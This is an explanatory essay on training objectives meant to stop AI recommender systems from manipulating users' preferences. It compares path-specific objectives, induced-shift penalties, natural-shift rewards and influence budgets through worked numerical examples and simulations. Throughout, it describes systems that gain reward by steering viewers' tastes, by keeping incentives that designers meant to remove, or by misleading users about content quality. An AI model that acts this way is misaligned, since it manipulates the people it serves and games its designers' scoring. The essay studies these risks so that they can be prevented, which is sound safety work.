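Causal discovery methods infer diagrams from patterns of statistical independence among the recorded variables. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes what these methods can recover when some variables are hidden. Even under favourable assumptions, the patterns identify only a class of diagrams. The number of graphs of the recorded variables in one class can grow faster than exponentially, and each graph represents infinitely many diagrams with hidden variables added.

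The methods may still show that one recorded variable influences another, and randomised recommendations can show whether this week's recommendations affect next week's choices. But the effect might pass through a viewer's tastes, her beliefs about the clips, or a habit. Adding a hidden variable in the middle of an arrow doesn't change any independence among the recorded variables, so the pattern of independences can't show which of these carries the effect. Assumptions about the form of the relationships, or data from several environments, can narrow the class of diagrams, but they don't show whether a hidden variable is a preference.

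If a designer overlooks an arrow in the causal graph, the system can keep the incentive that the designer meant to remove. Suppose the designer cuts the arrow from recommendations to tastes but doesn't realise that what people watch also shapes their tastes. The system can then still gain by steering what they watch to change their tastes.

The score also depends on where the line is drawn between beliefs and values. Suppose recommendations caused all of the viewer's rise in clip rate from 30% to 60%, and she would have stayed at 30% by default. The reward is her clip rate. The designer treats how much she values a good clip as Z, and her belief about how many clips are good as part of S. Her choices reveal only the product of the two, so each of the following explanations fits.

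| Designer's explanation of the rise | Her belief that a clip is good | Worth of a good clip to her | Clip rate with its worth held at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | 0.38 to 0.80 | 3 throughout | 60% |
| Some of each | 0.38 to 0.60 | 3 to 4.0 | 45% |
| Values only | 0.38 throughout | 3 to 6.3 | 30% |

The system gets credit for all, half or none of the rise, depending on which explanation the designer chose, and the person's observed choices can't rule that explanation out. Training would encourage the system to do more of the same if it got all the credit, but not if it got none.

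The designer can avoid this by treating beliefs as delicate too, in which case the score is 30% in every row. But then a system gets no credit when people watch because it truthfully told them that the clips have improved. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. They also list discovering the causal graph and observing psychological states among the obstacles to using their method.

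### Three baselines and a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the preferences that people would have had under the default.

| Baseline | Preferences used in the score | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that would develop under a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system well |
| State | Those that follow an assumed rule for how preferences evolve | He knows how preferences tend to change naturally |
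| Fixed | Those recorded at the start | He can record them, and they would change little |

Each baseline removes the incentive to control preferences as long as its estimate doesn't depend on anything the action affects, even if the estimate is wrong. But a wrong estimate can still make the system choose the wrong action.

The policy baseline draws preferences at random from the distribution expected under the default policy, rather than determining what a particular viewer would have liked. This resembles an interventional effect in statistics. Nabi and Benkeser explain that such effects require no cross-world assumption but measure something different. In the coin example, a randomly drawn taste has a 50% chance of matching what the viewer is watching under either layout. The old layout then scores 0.5 and the new one 0.9, so the system switches. Under cross-world independence, the old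 layout scored 1 and the new one 0.9, so the system kept the old one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the baselines in a recommender simulation designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. A matrix W gives the probability that each of ten types of user clicks on each of ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. The recommenders are neural networks that learn to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful ones replace the least successful, which favours recommenders whose users have become predictable.

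The researchers treated W as delicate and loyalty as robust. To apply the objective, they calculated each recommender's success as if W had followed one of the baselines. For the fixed baseline they used the original W, for the policy baseline they simulated random recommendations, and for the state baseline they made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step. They could do this because they had written the rule for how W changes and could read or overwrite every number in it. The simulation therefore tests whether the objective works when the designer already knows the preferences and the causal structure, but not whether anyone could learn them from real users.

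Given that knowledge, the objective worked largely as intended. Over 100 runs, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier method, which moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommendations more accurate. In this simulation, accurate recommendations speed up drift because people see the same topics more often. None of the methods eliminated drift, and even completely random recommendations caused some.

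## The assumptions inside objectives meant to prevent manipulation

Path-specific objectives are one of several kinds of anti-manipulation objective, a training objective meant to remove or penalise an AI system's reasons to change what people want. To use any of them, designers have to decide what counts as a preference, how preferences lead to choices, how preferences change over time, and which baseline to use. They can settle few of these questions with behavioural data, and different answers can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system.

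### A penalty on induced shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences. Its objective penalises changes that differ from "safe shifts", which the designer trusts not to be harmful.

In their model, a user's preferences at date t are a list of numbers u_t, and each item is a list x of the same length. The item's value to her is u_t · x, the sum of the products of matching entries. She chooses by the logit rule, and the designer knows her choice sensitivity. A neural network estimates her next preferences from her past recommendations and choices. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the researchers train the network to produce estimates that, combined with the logit rule, predict what users picked.

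The researchers say the task seems too difficult without a known choice rule or a similar assumption. Even with one, different estimates of a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. The researchers report that this caused no trouble in their simulation, which represents preferences and items as directions on a circle. But this representation assumes that every user's preferences are equally strong, which removes the usual difficulty of telling strong preferences from careful choosing. If a real user started to choose more carefully, the network could account for it only by changing its estimate of what she likes.

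They use two kinds of safe shift. One is no change at all from the initial preferences u_0. The other is the "natural" shift, which they define as the change that would occur under a recommender that shows random items. Ideally they would ask how preferences develop in someone able to see and consider all the available content, but no such person exists to supply data. The distance from a safe shift is

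Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user picks. The distance is therefore the value of her choices under the preferences she has, minus their value under the preferences she would have had. The recommender maximises engagement minus a weighted sum of the two distances. If each weight is one third, this objective equals the average value of her choices under her current, initial and natural preferences.

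In the simulation, users start with preferences near 130 degrees. Their choices are most predictable when their preferences are near 270 degrees, so a recommender can raise engagement by shifting their preferences there. The table shows the total value of users' choices for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
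|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, but people's choices suited their initial and natural preferences far better. The researchers treat the sum as a better proxy for "true value" than engagement alone. But they trained the penalised recommenders to maximise that sum, so the last column shows that training worked but doesn't establish that the sum measures what is good for people.

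In the last row, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. People's choices suited their initial preferences better than the preferences they had by then. The penalty therefore measures how well people's choices suit certain preferences, not how far their preferences have moved.

A real designer would have only the network's estimates. When the researchers used those estimates both to train and to judge the long-term recommenders, the penalised one still scored higher, at 15.15 to 7.17. The true scores were 15.52 and 3.36, so the estimates were accurate for the penalised recommender but much too favourable to the unpenalised one. The estimated value of the unpenalised recommender's users' choices under natural preferences was 1.48, but the true value was −1.83.

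The network also performed nearly as well as possible when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate choice rule, but larger errors in the rule made it perform worse. Inaccurate rules predicted choices less well, which could help a designer notice them, but the designer could not detect a wrong rule that predicted choices as well as the correct one.

### Frozen preferences and natural shifts

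In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems that can change how people evaluate things. One objective scores everything by the person's initial reward function. The system can still have a reason to influence her under this objective. Her later preferences don't count toward the score, but they affect what she does, so the system can gain by preventing her preferences from changing. In the soup-making game, a cook who starts out caring only about serving plates would serve fewer of them once she came to like handling onions. A robot that scores her work by her initial preferences can get a higher score by keeping her away from the onions.

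Such a system can also have an incentive to change a person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he was living it. A system that follows his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, even though by then he rates each further day as a poet at −10.

A natural-shift reward replaces the initial reward function with the ones the person would have had if the system had done nothing. At each date, the score of an action is

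Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ

Here R_θ is the person's reward function in cognitive state θ. This objective lets her change her mind, but only as she would have without the system, so a teacher or therapist gets no credit for helping her develop better preferences. It also doesn't help the poet, because his ambition would have stayed the same if the system had done nothing.

Two other objectives are stricter. One allows only policies under which the person's cognitive states develop exactly as they would under inaction. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, this leaves the system nothing to do. The other, which they call ParetoUD, allows influence if the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then doesn't have to decide which of the person's preferences should count, but does have to know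 all the preferences the person could develop, and any one of them can rule out a policy.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran's cap on preference change limits influence instead of forbidding it. They measure it at each date as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t stands for the person's preferences alone, π is the system's policy, π₀ is a baseline policy and d is some measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over all dates must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ.

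Because the formula compares average preferences, a system that was equally likely to make a viewer love clips or hate them might use none of its budget. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could move someone that whole distance in one step. A lasting change uses more of the budget at every date, so a shift of 1 that lasts ten dates uses 10 units of it.

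Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of distance, limits and baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. They concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

A separate constraint forbids a system from increasing people's factual errors but allows it to reduce them. Kanwal and Tran also cite earlier research in which correcting students' mistaken beliefs about learning changed their educational preferences. But the formula for influence makes no exception for such changes, so a system could use up its budget by correcting students' mistakes.

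### One record, several penalties

The table compares the assumptions of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with natural-shift rewards, because both score actions by the preferences people would have had otherwise.

| Objective | What counts as preference | Choice rule | Source of the dynamics | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced-shift penalty | Whatever guides present choices | Logit, with known sensitivity | A network trained on past choices | Initial preferences and a random recommender |
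| Initial-preference reward | The reward function learned at the start | Usually logit, with full information | Not needed for the score | Preferences at the start |
| Natural-shift reward | The whole cognitive state | Usually logit, with full information | Assumed known | Inaction |
| No-influence constraint | The whole cognitive state | Usually logit, with full information | Assumed known | Inaction |
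| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could reach | Usually logit, with full information | Assumed known | Inaction |
| Path-specific objective | Whatever the designer labels delicate | None specified | The designer's causal diagram | A default policy, an assumed rule or initial preferences |
| Influence budget | Several layers of preference, separate from beliefs | None specified | Still to be learned | Left open |

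These assumptions determine what an objective implies about the viewer whose clip rate rose from 30% to 60%. If beta is 1, D, the value of a clip to her minus that of a documentary, rose by 1.25. An objective might penalise the part of this rise that comes from her values.

| Explanation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her taste for clips grew | 1.25 |
| She came to expect more good clips, and documentaries lost some of their value to her | 0.61 |
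| Only her beliefs changed | 0 |
| The service started a clip whenever she failed to choose | 0 |

All four explanations fit her choices exactly, so the designer can't determine from the record which penalty to apply. The first figure also depends on beta and the baseline. It would be 0.63 if beta were 2. If random recommendations would have brought her to 45% through the same growth in taste, only 0.61 of the rise counts against the service.

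The 2022 method would show a change in preferences even if only her beliefs had changed, because it treats whatever explains her present choices as her preferences. If she came to expect better clips, the network's output would show a new preference for clips.

Its distance formula can also give different results for the same choices, because her choices show only the difference in value between a clip and a documentary. Suppose a documentary was always worth 0 to her, and a clip rose from −0.85 to 0.41. She now picks clips 60% of the time, so the distance from her initial preferences is 0.6 × 1.25, or 0.75 per choice. Suppose instead that a clip was always worth 0, and a documentary fell from 0.85 to −0.41. Her choices would be the same, but because she picks documentaries 40% of the time, the distance would be 0.4 × (−1.25), or −0.5, and the penalty would become a bonus. The simulation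 avoids this ambiguity because, on a circle, the values of items in all directions average zero.

### Learning how preferences change

Several of these objectives require the designer to know how people's preferences change. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues sketch how he might learn this. He first groups people by their current cognitive state and applies a reward-learning method to each group, which gives him one reward function per state. He then uses records of many people over time to estimate how often each cognitive state follows another under each action the system takes.

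This requires that different people can be in the same cognitive state, that such people change in the same way, and that the records cover every state and transition that matters. The designer also has to observe cognitive states, which he can't do. If he sorted people by behaviour instead, he could group very different people together.

Suppose one viewer thinks that 38% of clips are good and values a good clip at 3, while another thinks that 80% are good and values a good clip at 1.44. If a documentary is worth 2 to both and beta is 1, both pick clips 30% of the time. The service then tells them, truthfully, that 60% of clips are good, and both believe it. The first viewer's clip rate rises to 45% and the second's falls to 24%. A designer who had put both viewers in the same state would wrongly conclude that telling viewers the true percentage raises the clip rate of each slightly, to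 about 35%.

The 2022 method does not require observing cognitive states, but it does require knowledge of how preferences lead to choices. The 2024 procedure can learn a reward function for each state, but only if somebody can already tell which state each person is in.

Reward-learning methods pick up more than preferences. For example, they may infer from a weak chess player's moves that she is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore speak of cognitive states instead. They think it would be strange to call a change in someone's beliefs a change in her reward function, but expect that designers may sometimes have to do so for lack of a better model. A designer who did model beliefs separately could score outcomes as the person would if her beliefs were correct. The system would then gain nothing by deceiving her, but the designer would have to decide which beliefs are correct.

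### Identical problems and opposite judgements

Knowing the dynamics exactly would still not show which influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. In the first, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He doesn't want this now, but once he believed them he would want to see more. In the second, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she had exercised she would be glad of it and want more nudges.

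The numbers are the same in both cases. If the system acts, the person is in the second state at the next step, and if it does nothing, the person is in the first.

| Person's state | System does nothing | System acts |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is, or Diana tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist, or Diana energised | −100 | 100 |

Suppose both people start in the first state and the system has three steps. If the objective scores each step by the person's preferences at that time, acting at every step scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so the system should act on both people. If it scores every step by their initial preferences, acting at every step scores −300, so the system should leave both alone. A natural-shift reward also favours leaving them alone, because neither person's preferences would change if the system did nothing.

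Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. An objective that depends only on these numbers can't recommend both, because it can't distinguish the two cases.

The description arguably leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the material shown to Bob is true. Carroll and colleagues accept that the specification is incomplete, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant in practice. If a designer added that the conspiracy theories are false, the two problems would no longer be identical, but the designer would still need the normative assumption that false beliefs make Bob's later approval count for less. The judgement about Diana is also open to dispute because, as Carroll and colleagues note, nudging her against her wishes may be paternalistic.

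### Limiting influence on behaviour

A designer could try to avoid these problems by limiting a system's influence on behaviour, whatever the cause. For example, the designer could periodically give viewers a fixed menu without recommendations and require that their clip rate stay within 10 percentage points of a control group's. A randomised trial could measure the average difference without assuming a choice rule or a value for beta, and without separating beliefs from values. Kanwal and Tran's comparison of choices in a fixed context comes close to this. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues considered measuring behaviour instead of preferences, but objected that this would leave out the preferences underlying the behaviour.

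The designer would still need a baseline, since he has to decide what the control group sees. An average can also hide changes in individuals. If half the viewers went from 30% to 60% and the other half from 60% to 30%, the average would stay at 45%.

The main drawback of such a limit is that it forbids honest information that changes what people do. Suppose the share of good clips really rises from 38% to 80%, and the service tells the viewer. Her clip rate rises from 30% to 60%. If a documentary is worth 2 to her, a good clip 3 and a bad clip 0, the average value of her evenings rises from 2.12 to 2.24. Suppose instead that the share stays at 38% and the service falsely tells her it is 80%. Her clip rate rises just as much, but the average value falls from 1.74 to 1.48. The 10-point limit forbids both messages. It would also stop a health service from persuading many smokers to quit.

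The limit can also miss a change in values. If the service made her twice as fond of good clips while convincing her that they were half as common, she would keep choosing clips 30% of the time.

To exempt honest information, the designer would have to work out how much of a change in behaviour came from that information, which again requires separating beliefs from values. He could instead forbid the service from making false statements, which requires no model of the viewer's mind. But the service could still influence what she wants by choosing which true things to tell her.
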